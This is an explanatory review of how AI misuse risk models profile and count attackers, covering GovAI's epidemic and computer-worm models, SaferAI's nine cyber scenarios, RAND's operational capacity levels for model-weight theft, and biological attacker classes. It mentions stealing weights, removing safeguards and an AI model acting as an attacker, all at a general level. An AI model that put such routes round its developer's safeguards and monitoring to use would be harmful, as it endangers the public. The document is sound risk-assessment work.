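# Threat-Actor Profiles and Actor Counts in AI Misuse Risk Models

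## What a misuse risk model needs to know about attackers

An artificial intelligence (AI) misuse risk model is a structured estimate of how likely people are to deliberately cause harm with the help of an AI system, and how much harm they might cause. Developers already test their systems for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in widely used software or coaching a beginner through laboratory work. To estimate annual deaths or financial losses from those test results, a modeler also needs to know who would use the system, how able they are, how many of them exist and how many would try to cause harm.

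A threat actor, which some writers call an "adversary", is a person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm. Its capability is what it can carry out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides capability into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Intent is the wish to cause the harm in question. Modellers usually express it as willingness, the probability that an actor would attack if able. Zhang criticises risk assessments for routinely leaving such assumptions unstated. If a policy refers to "well-resourced" attackers without specifying how much money or how many people that means, an evaluator has little to test against.

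### The basic calculation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as a product of three things: how often someone sets a harmful chain of events going, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. For misuse they split the first of these into a number of actors and a number of attempts per actor. The result is the general equation of the field:

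Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

A modeller calculates the expected harm from each kind of actor and adds up the results. Expected harm is an average weighted by probability. If an attack has a 20% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $10 billion, the expected harm for that year is $2 billion, although the most likely outcome is no harm.

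*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter form that combines actors and attempts into one yearly volume of attacks, multiplies it by the probability of success and the harm, and sums over attack pathways. This is enough to calculate total risk. Murray and colleagues prefer to separate actors from attempts because AI could both tempt more people to attack and let each attacker work faster. If the volume of attacks doubled, the combined figure would not show which of these changes was responsible.

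Modellers need to calculate the risk at least twice, once without the AI capability under study, which gives the baseline, and once with it. The difference is the harm that AI adds, which modellers call marginal risk. Uplift is the increase in an actor's ability, speed or reach that comes from using AI.

An invented example shows how much depends on the actors. Suppose a world with only two kinds of attacker.

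| | Amateurs | Professional teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10,000 | 5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability of success | 0.1% | 50% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $5 million |

Baseline harm is $6 million a year, most of it from five teams. If an AI system raises the amateurs' chance of success tenfold, to 1%, and the teams' chance from 50% to 60%, the amateurs' share rises to $10 million and the teams' to $6 million. Total harm rises by $10 million, $9 million of it from the amateurs.

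If the modeller has miscounted and only 1,000 amateurs exist, the same AI system adds $0.9 million through the amateurs and $1 million through the teams. The teams are then the larger source of added risk, even though no one's skill has changed.

Mistakes about the profile can distort the estimate even more. If 50 of the 10,000 amateurs in the earlier example (0.5%) have the habits and skills of professional teams, the baseline before any AI is about $56 million a year instead of $6 million. The reliability of a head count therefore depends on how accurately the model sorts actors into classes.

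### Three published models

Few groups have published full models of this sort. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on the subject, names a small number of publications as the foundation of current methods. Two models from the non-profit research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) and a set from SaferAI describe attackers in the most usable detail.

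**Lone-actor epidemics.** Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, covers one narrow danger: that an individual or a group of up to five people, acting under no organisation or state, causes an epidemic. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. The model sorts possible attackers by education into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. Its result is the product of six factors, whose initials give it the name ALORED:

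- Number of actors (A): people in each group who also have enough money to make an attempt.
- Laboratory success rate (L): the share who could make a known virus if nobody stood in their way.
- Operational success rate (O): the share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles, such as supplier checks and the police.
- Radicalisation rate (R): the share who would start a serious attempt in a given year, which Righetti takes as at least a month of effort.
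- Escalation probability (E): the chance that a release grows into an epidemic.
- Potential damages (D): the deaths that would follow.

These factors divide the four terms of the general equation more finely. A is the number of actors, R stands in for attempts per actor per year, L, O and E together make up the probability of success, and D is the harm. Righetti grades the evidence as good for A and D, middling for O, and poor for L, R and E. The evidence is therefore strongest on how many educated people exist and how deadly pandemics are, and weaker on whether those people would attempt an attack and succeed.

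No lone actor has caused an epidemic, so the weak factors need indirect evidence. One source is a reference class, a set of comparable past events that stands in for an event with little or no record. For example, Righetti looked at past terrorist plots to judge how long a would-be attacker keeps trying, and used how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships as a sanity check. The usual unit for rates of rare acts is the person-year, one person observed for one year. Two million people observed for five years make ten million person-years, so four attacks among them would be a rate of 0.4 per million person-years.

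Righetti gives most estimates with a 90% credible interval, the range that an estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The intervals for the results come from Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each uncertain input and records the spread of the answers. The estimated baseline probability of a lone-actor epidemic is 0.15% a year, with an interval from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold range.

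SaferAI applied the method of Murray and colleagues to nine cyber scenarios. Each combines one kind of actor, one kind of target and one method of attack. The categories allow 560 combinations, which the team narrowed to nine by considering what attackers have done in the past, what is plausible, and where AI would help. It excluded amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, for instance. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state, and include ransomware gangs and sabotage of infrastructure. They are a sample of possible attacks, so adding up their risks does not give the total risk from cybercrime.

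The actors are based on a five-step scale of operational capacity from the research institute RAND. Each scenario has its own figures for the number of actors, attempts per actor per year, the chance of passing each step of the attack, and the damage. To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts what a figure would become if a given test problem were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve. The experts answered in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. SaferAI also put the questions to language models playing the part of experts.

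**Data-damaging worms.** A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), GovAI's second model, covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large scale, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. It converts RAND's scale into five classes of actor, from hobbyists (TA1) to the most capable states (TA5). It counts each state as one actor, however many hacking teams the state runs, and assumes that all actors in a class are equally capable.

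For each class, Halstead and Righetti multiply the probability that a randomly chosen member could launch such a worm within a year by the probability that at least one member would be willing to. Call the product p. The chance that some class attacks is then

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

With two classes, at 10% and 20%, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. Adding the probabilities would give 30%, because addition double-counts years in which both attack. Multiplying the chance of an attack by the damage gives the expected harm from the first major worm of the year. The model excludes later worms because a first attack could prompt defenders to improve security or inspire imitators. The formula also assumes the classes are independent. If one leaked tool enabled several classes at once, the same individual probabilities would give a lower chance of at least one attack.

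The worm model has no separate term for the number of actors. The number instead affects the willingness estimate, because a larger class is more likely to contain at least one willing member. If each member independently had a 0.1% chance of being willing, the chance of at least one being willing would be about 10% in a class of 100, 63% in a class of 1,000 and nearly 100% in a class of 10,000. A respondent who gives a single figure for the whole class has to make this calculation intuitively. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been preferable.

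These models define "baseline" differently. Murray and colleagues use a world in which attackers make negligible or no use of AI. Halstead and Righetti use a world in which AI stops improving, so their baseline includes the AI tools of 2025, when they began their survey. If attackers were already getting some help from AI in 2025, the same AI system would show a smaller marginal risk against the second baseline than against the first.

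### Who could, who could with AI, and who would

Righetti's factors separate three questions that discussions of misuse often confuse: who could attack now, who could attack with AI, and who would. Multiplying A, L and O at their baseline values gives the number of people who could succeed today. Raising L and O to account for AI help gives the number who could succeed with it. Almost everyone in both groups is a scientist or graduate with no wish to attack, and only R accounts for intent.

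The phrase "number of actors" can refer to different groups. In Righetti's model, it means people with a certain education and enough money, whatever their intentions. In the method of Murray and colleagues, it means threat actors who conduct the type of attack in question, so the count already accounts for ability and intent. Using Righetti's figure in Murray and colleagues' equation would therefore treat every biologist with enough money as an active attacker.

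Halstead and Righetti report that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released computer worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. Halstead and Righetti conclude that many low-skilled actors have lost the ability to carry out such attacks more than the desire to, and would return if AI made attacks easier. This is a reasonable conclusion, but it assumes that today's hobbyists have the same motives as those of twenty years ago.

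Who could attack with AI depends on more than the AI system. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes lone actors as gaining mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while their limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into action. Insiders can get around checks that stop outsiders. States are already highly capable and may gain little in proportion, but a small gain could matter more in absolute terms when they have specialists and advanced laboratories to use it. The review therefore recommends that tests report uplift separately for each kind of user. Similarly, in the invented example above, the teams' chance of success rose by only a fifth, but that increase was worth $1 million a year.

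GovAI's two models assume a given level of AI help to attackers. Righetti supposes an AI system that raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps with planning. Halstead and Righetti suppose one that enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the most powerful kind of software exploit within three months. Both models then work out the consequences. Separate tests are needed to determine whether a real system provides that much help.

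AI might also make more people willing to attack, by making a form of attack more widely known or by making success look likelier to someone who would otherwise not bother. Righetti allows for this by doubling the radicalisation rate of the two groups without doctorates in the AI scenario. The problem is greater in cybercrime, because money attracts imitators. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's work, a reader asked whether attacks would multiply once a method proved profitable, and whether defenders would then respond and cut the returns. The person who replied agreed, but doubted that asking experts for one total figure would work better. Halstead and Righetti had their respondents estimate both the separate factors and the overall risk, so that a gap between the two answers might expose a fault in the model.

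## The five operational capacity levels from model-weight security

SaferAI and GovAI both took their classes of cyber attacker from a scale that RAND devised for another purpose, protecting AI companies from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) examined how a company could stop attackers from copying a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

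By 2024 several AI companies had published policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models. The policies often named the kind of attacker a model should be safe from, but gave no concrete plan for stopping that attacker. Two companies that promised protection against criminals could also mean very different attackers. RAND accepts such differences when a company risks only its own money, but considers them a problem when a theft could harm the public. It therefore defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels. For example, a company at security level 3 can probably stop an OC3 operation.

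| Level and title | People | Expertise | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no prior access to the target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
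| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; no prior access, except for insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several fields, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies |
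| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art in several fields | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states value most |

RAND gives the definitions priority over the titles, which are only examples. A group called a syndicate that consists of one hacker with $5,000 and a few weeks would therefore run OC2 operations. Each level includes the capacities of all the levels below it. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, so real attackers can fall between them.

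Halstead and Righetti point out that the budget limit rises unevenly, by a factor of 10 from OC1 to OC2, 100 from OC2 to OC3, 10 from OC3 to OC4 and 100 from OC4 to OC5. An operation with $100,000 has ten times the OC2 limit, so it belongs in OC3, together with operations that cost ten times as much. A model that gives all OC3 attackers the same chance of success therefore averages over a wide range of budgets.

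Labour rises at a different rate from money. If "several" means five, OC5's "years" means three, and people work 250 days a year, the five levels need roughly 5, 25, 1,000, 25,000 and 750,000 person-days. Labour therefore increases fivefold from OC1 to OC2, then 25-fold to 40-fold at each later step.

The budgets also leave out most of what a state has already paid for. OC4's $10 million, spread over 100 people for a year, comes to $100,000 each, which would cover little beyond wages. RAND explains that states build tools and infrastructure once and reuse them, so each additional attack costs little. Its example is a method for taking over a computer through the Chrome browser, which might cost $500,000. A criminal group would have to buy it, but an intelligence agency may already own one. A gang with $10 million can therefore do much less than an agency that spends $10 million on an operation.

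### How RAND rated each level's chances

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of attacking a company to obtain its model weights, and rated how likely an operation at each level would be to carry out each one. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who gave initial scores, commented on the provisional results and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or comments that RAND could not average, so it describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion.

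A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These seven vectors show how the scores vary:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a zero-day) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
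| Tampering with outside code that the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting into a network with no outside connection (air-gapped) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting an agent hired by the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND treats a vector as feasible for a level if it scores above 1. By that test, OC1 operations can use 10 of the 38 vectors, OC2 operations 15, OC3 operations 29, OC4 operations 37 and OC5 operations all 38. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3.

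Part of that gain comes from insiders. RAND put disgruntled employees and criminal gangs in the same level because defending against them costs a similar amount, although their abilities differ. It then scored each attack vector for whichever member of the level was best at it. For example, direct physical access to sensitive systems rises from 1 at OC2 to 3 at OC3 because an employee may already have a badge for the building. A modeller who used the OC3 scores to describe a ransomware gang on another continent would overstate what the gang can do.

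Three other features of the scores matter to anyone who borrows them for a misuse model:

- **The target is weakly defended.** RAND assumed an average technology company with only widely available security. It counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained.
- **A score of 1 can still mean a serious risk.** The scores describe a single operation, and small chances accumulate over a large class, as they do for willingness. With 50 amateurs at an independent 5% each, the chance of at least one success is about 92%.
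- **The scores already include some willingness.** RAND asked how likely it was that the weakness existed, that the attacker could exploit it, and that the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. A modeller who multiplied a score by a separate estimate of willingness would count part of that reluctance twice.

The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many of those with national security experience told RAND that the great majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected attacks would understate what states can do. The scores for states therefore depend more on testimony from a few insiders.

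### The same levels applied to knowledge

RAND used the levels again in July 2026 in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which examines how a company could protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. The report reprints the 2024 definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged, lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, and proposes five matching "insight security levels". An idea is harder to guard than a file of weights because an employee can reveal it in a short conversation.

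The 20 participating experts judged several vectors feasible even for the weakest attackers (OC1), including social engineering, exposed passwords, former employees and tampering with open-source software. In 2024, RAND had given OC1 a score of only 1 for tampering with outside code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the high ratings mainly to defenders' mistakes, which amateurs can exploit as well as professionals can.

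Because the asset and the scoring both differed, the change does not show that amateurs improved by that much in two years. The 2024 scores stood for a probability of success. In 2026, each expert marked a vector as feasible or not, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. If nine in ten experts think an amateur could conceivably succeed, the score is high even if they all consider success unlikely. A modeller can reuse the definitions of the levels in a new setting, but needs new estimates of what each level can achieve there.

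### An earlier military scale

Security specialists had ranked attackers long before they worried about model weights. In 2013 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, set out six tiers in the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. It grouped them in pairs:

- Tiers I and II rely on malicious code that other people have written.
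- Tiers III and IV write their own tools, use publicly known flaws and discover new ones.
- Tiers V and VI have the resources to create flaws in the systems they want to attack, for example by interfering with the supply of components.

The task force drew the tiers as a pyramid, with a vast number of parties in Tiers I and II at the base and only a few states in Tiers V and VI at the top. It gave each tier a nominal investment in dollars. Like RAND, it used the tiers to plan defences. Good security could handle Tiers I and II. The military would also have to prepare for attacks from Tiers III and IV that got through. The task force thought full protection against Tiers V and VI impossible and recommended deterrence, with nuclear weapons as the last resort.

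The main difference is that the Defense Science Board ranked attackers by whether they use, find or create flaws, while RAND ranks them by their people, time and money. Technical dividing lines can become outdated quickly. The Board's task force associated supply-chain tampering with its top tiers, though it largely had computer hardware in mind. Eleven years later, RAND's experts gave an OC3 operation a 60–80% chance of tampering with the outside code that a company uses. Dividing lines based on resources last longer, although AI agents that do skilled work cheaply could weaken the link between budget and ability.

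RAND also drew on STIX, a standard format security teams use to share information about threats. According to Zhang, its current vocabulary has twelve types of actor, seven roles and seven degrees of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic". Analysts use these terms to label attackers they have already observed. The terms give little information about how many people or how much money an attacker has, so an evaluator could not use them to set up a test.

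### From operations to actors

RAND's levels classify operations, and one actor can run many kinds of operation. A misuse model needs classes of actors instead, because it multiplies the number of actors by the number of attempts per actor.

SaferAI and GovAI made the same conversion. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the report on SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, define an OC3 actor as one that would carry out operations at OC3 level at most. Halstead and Righetti give the actors a scale of their own. A TA1 actor can reach OC1 and no higher, a TA2 actor OC2, a TA3 actor OC3 and a TA4 actor OC4, while a TA5 actor can reach OC5. Their examples are:

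- TA1: hobbyist hackers.
- TA2: individual professional hackers.
- TA3: well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial espionage organisations.
- TA4: some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran.
- TA5: the most capable states, such as the United States, China and Russia.

The computer worm model's definition of OC3 leaves out the insiders whom RAND included. This suits the model, since an employee's access and grievances do not help them write a worm.

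Some companies use the levels as names for groups without explaining the conversion. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025, which Zhang quotes, refers to "RAND OC3 groups". It argues that the people who would gain most from AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal a model. This argument does not cover the case where a more capable group steals the weights and then publishes or sells them.

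SaferAI did not treat the attacker's motive and the target's defences as separate dimensions, because it could infer them from the actor, target and method. These are the nine scenarios it modelled:

| | Scenario | Actor | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceiving staff, including through fraudulent business emails |
| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Buying login details, then stealing data or extorting the owner |
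| 3 | Access broking | OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing, and malware that collects login details |
| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic from many machines |
| 5 | Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Small enterprises with money or valuable data | Breaking in through a public-facing application, then encrypting data and threatening to publish it |
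| 6 | Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Large enterprises with money or valuable data | As in scenario 5 |
| 7 | Sabotage, small site | OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Moving from the office network to industrial controls, then disrupting them |
| 8 | Sabotage, large site | OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | As in scenario 7 |
| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | Defence, government and communications | Malware that changes its own code, and theft of data |

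SaferAI screened combinations for past use, plausibility and expected help from AI, and removed scenarios that closely resembled others. Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This proportion is not an estimate for all cyberattacks, because SaferAI had already excluded attacks for which it expected AI to have no effect.

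The table also gives each scenario a single class of actor. The two ransomware scenarios differ in victim size, as do the two sabotage scenarios, so that SaferAI could test whether AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. No pair compares the same attack by two classes of actor. If AI enabled an OC2 hacker to run a ransomware campaign, the model could represent that hacker only as an additional OC3 actor.

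SaferAI's state scenarios are less detailed than its criminal ones. It divides attacks into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods based on real incidents. It sometimes models the particular technique criminals use at a step, but for OC4 and OC5 actors it often models only the general step, such as gaining initial access, because the techniques are often unknown or vary widely.

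### Where the conversion runs into trouble

RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. They can also run cheaper operations. The TA5 class therefore describes the most such a state can do and is a poor guide to its typical attempt. The worm model needs that maximum because it concerns who could launch a rare and difficult attack.

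Suppose a state runs 103 operations a year against air-gapped networks, 100 at OC4 level and three at OC5. If we take the middle of RAND's ranges, each OC4 operation has a 30% chance of success and each OC5 operation has a 70% chance, so the state can expect about 32 successes. A modeller who assigned the 70% chance to all 103 operations because the actor is a TA5 state would expect about 72.

RAND's OC2 covers both individual professionals and skilled groups on low-priority jobs. A modeller who divided all recorded OC2 attacks by the number of TA2 hackers would wrongly credit those hackers with attacks that gangs and states carried out.

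Halstead and Righetti count each state as one actor, which they note is unusual in cybersecurity threat modelling. Their choice makes sense for a destructive worm if a government would have to approve the attack. It fits less well if teams within the state act on their own initiative. With 20 independent teams, each with a 1% chance of launching a worm in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%. If the government instead makes a single decision with a 1% chance of approval, the chance for the whole state is 1%.

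For routine operations, a modeller can count either states or teams, as long as the unit stays the same throughout. One state that makes 100 attempts a year is equivalent to 20 teams that make five each. But public reporting on hackers often names teams, while RAND's figure of more than 100 operations applies to a whole country. Multiplying 20 teams by 100 attempts would therefore wrongly give 2,000 attempts a year.

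RAND lists well-resourced terrorist organisations as typical of OC3, but its definition of that level calls for about ten experienced security professionals with major hacking infrastructure. A terrorist group with $50 million and one competent hacker would have more money than an OC4 operation but only the skills of an OC2 operation. Classifying the group by its money would overstate what it could do this month, while going by its current skills would ignore its ability to hire. Zhang avoids this problem by rating technical skill, organisation, infrastructure and money separately.

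The choice matters more when the model includes AI. If an AI system can supply missing technical skill, it removes the rich group's main obstacle. An equally skilled lone hacker with $5,000 would gain the same skill but still lack money and staff. A single scale puts both in TA2, so a model that treats all members of a class alike would assign them the same uplift.

Some attackers buy capabilities they lack. In SaferAI's second scenario, an OC2 actor buys stolen login details, and the access brokers in the third scenario collect such details. The Defense Science Board would put a gang that relies entirely on other people's code in its lowest two tiers, however rich the gang was. On RAND's scale, the same gang could reach OC3 if it had the people, money and infrastructure. RAND's approach is better for estimating damage because a bought tool harms the victim as much as a home-made one.

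An actor's class also depends on what is for sale or has leaked. The exploits behind the WannaCry and NotPetya worms came from the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, and Halstead and Righetti report that both worms used them within two months. While those exploits worked, attackers could skip what they consider the hardest part of building such a worm. A table that assigns each actor a fixed class would not have shown this change in what attackers could do.

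### Sorting by the kind of help

The chief executive of the security company Irregular co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) classifies attackers differently, using a grid. The rows run from people with no technical background, through technical non-experts and specialists such as cybercrime organisations and cybersecurity experts, to states, with a final row for an AI model that acts by itself. The columns show three ways AI could help: raising an attacker's expertise, increasing the scale of attacks, and letting someone else build a tool that the attacker then uses.

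The grid shows that the same AI system could help different attackers in different ways. With more expertise, a technical non-expert might run a whole attack alone, a cybercrime organisation might break into well-defended targets, and a state might invent new forms of attack. With more scale, the cybercrime organisation could send personalised phishing messages in bulk, and the state could run many more long-term intrusions. RAND's levels do not separate gains in expertise from gains in scale. A cybercrime organisation that used AI to send a hundred times as many phishing messages would remain an OC3 actor, although it could do far more harm.

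The column for tools built by others covers criminals who buy access. Irregular lists automated attack tools as possible for every human attacker from the technical non-expert up. An attacker using one might never use an AI system directly, so the AI developer's checks on its own users would not detect the attack.

Irregular gives no budgets, team sizes or probabilities, so a modeller cannot put the grid directly into the general equation. The grid is more useful for deciding which term to change. Greater scale raises the number of attempts per actor, greater expertise raises the probability of success, and a tool that many people can use raises the number of actors.

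## Actor types in models of biological and chemical misuse

Models of biological and chemical misuse give more weight to scientific training than RAND's levels do, because laboratory skill is harder to buy or copy than hacking skill. A hacker who lacks a skill can often get a tool that supplies it. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and from mentors and struggle to put it into written instructions.

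Righetti sets out five classes of attacker for biological misuse:

| Class | People and training | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5 people, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic set-up at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5 people with PhDs in a relevant field | Possible access to a university facility | $10,000 to $1 million |
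| Somewhat capable groups | Up to tens of people with relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable groups | More than tens of people with relevant PhDs, plausibly with state ties | Purpose-built | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable groups | A world-class team from industry and academia, probably with state ties | State of the art | $100 million to $10 billion |

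The two classes of individuals have the same budget, so they differ only in training and facilities. The budget ranges for groups overlap, so an organisation with $50 million could be somewhat or moderately capable, and one with $500 million could be moderately or highly capable. Where the ranges overlap, a modeller has to classify an organisation by its staff and laboratories.

Righetti's epidemic model covers only the two classes of individuals. Individuals are among the attackers least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to improve their chances. Righetti recommends studying states and well-funded groups separately, and describes the results for individuals as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

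### NIST's criteria

Righetti drew on the criteria in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance for AI developers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For chemical and biological misuse, the draft separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from everyone else. It then offers three example profiles of non-state actors:

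- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to relevant facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD or equivalent experience
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

NIST attaches no budgets to these profiles. Righetti added the dollar ranges and split the well-resourced end of the scale by size instead of political status, so a wealthy movement and a government programme could both count as moderately capable groups. This works for estimating what an attacker could do, but less well for estimating whether the attacker would act, because governments and movements make decisions differently.

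NIST recommends judging each actor on four dimensions: scientific expertise and laboratory experience, available time, ability to acquire materials, and ability to access AI models and use them well. This last ability includes building tools around a model, retraining it on private data, getting past its safeguards and stealing its weights. Righetti's classes don't include this ability, so a biologist who only types in questions would be in a higher class than a software engineer who can remove a model's safeguards, even though the engineer might get more help from the model.

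The draft also divides the obstacles an attacker faces into technical, operational and motivational barriers. These correspond closely to three of Righetti's factors: the laboratory success rate, the operational success rate and the radicalisation rate. An actor's class mostly describes their ability to overcome the technical barrier, since training such as a doctorate in virology does little to help someone avoid the police.

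### What past attackers spent

Righetti gives spending estimates for several historical actors. The last column below shows which of the five classes each actor would fit by spending alone.

| Actor | Estimated spending | Classes with a matching budget |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda, the plot of 11 September 2001 | $900,000 | Both classes of individuals |
| South Africa's biological weapons programme | $30 million | Somewhat or moderately capable group |
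| Aum Shinrikyo, all weapons of mass destruction | About $60 million | Somewhat or moderately capable group |
| Iraq's biological weapons programme | $80 million | Somewhat or moderately capable group |
| United States biological weapons programme | $700 million | Moderately or highly capable group |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | $35 billion | Above every range |

The comparison is rough because Righetti adjusts the figures for al-Qaeda and Aum for inflation but does not mark the state figures as adjusted, and because the programmes ran for different lengths of time.

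Even so, spending is a poor way to separate these actors. Aum, a Japanese religious cult, spent about twice as much as the South African state. The Soviet programme, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) calls "shockingly large", cost 50 times as much as the American one. A single class for states would cover spending from $30 million to $35 billion, a thousandfold range.

Al-Qaeda had an estimated income of $30 million a year, and the 2001 plot cost about 3% of that. The plot's budget would have suited a lone actor, although carrying it out required an organisation. Al-Qaeda had enough income to pay for a somewhat capable group, but it would also have needed scientists and a laboratory to belong to that class.

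Spending also does little to explain the deadliest biological attack by a non-state actor in recent decades, the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one highly skilled individual. Righetti's definition of that class includes possible access to a university facility, but Ivins was an insider at a specialised government laboratory.

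A review that Righetti cites counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, more than half of them from the 2001 anthrax letters. By contrast, Rhodesia's government killed hundreds of African nationalists with its chemical and biological programme in the 1970s. These cases suggest that trained staff and proper facilities matter a great deal, but they are too few to estimate a success rate for any class of actor.

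### Money without practice

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a rich group that failed. Righetti puts its wealth at between $500 million and $2 billion, so its weapons work cost between 3% and 12% of its wealth. Righetti does not count it as a lone actor because more than five members worked on the weapons. The group tried several times to produce biological agents, including anthrax, and failed. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

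Aum's total weapons spending was about 60 times the top of Righetti's budget range for individuals, so lack of money is a poor explanation for its biological failures. Lack of tacit skill is a better one, because a team with money can buy equipment and supplies at once but still has to practise, make mistakes and work out what went wrong.

Practice is riskier for a secret group than for a university laboratory, which can repeat a failed experiment the next day. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that extensive experiments expose a group to surveillance and infiltration. The group's members are rarely elite scientists, and a failed innovation wastes scarce time and resources.

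However, Aum's history does not show that lack of skill was what caused its biological weapons to fail. CSIS also lists laboratory infrastructure, access to materials, safety and organisational competence among the constraints on terrorist groups, and a cult could be weak in any of them. Aum was not incompetent at everything, since with the same leadership and money it later succeeded with a chemical weapon, sarin. A modeller who applied the five biological classes to chemical weapons would therefore need new success rates for each class. NIST adds that some attackers already have a good chance of success by certain routes, including some chemical ones, so AI would add less to the risk in those cases.

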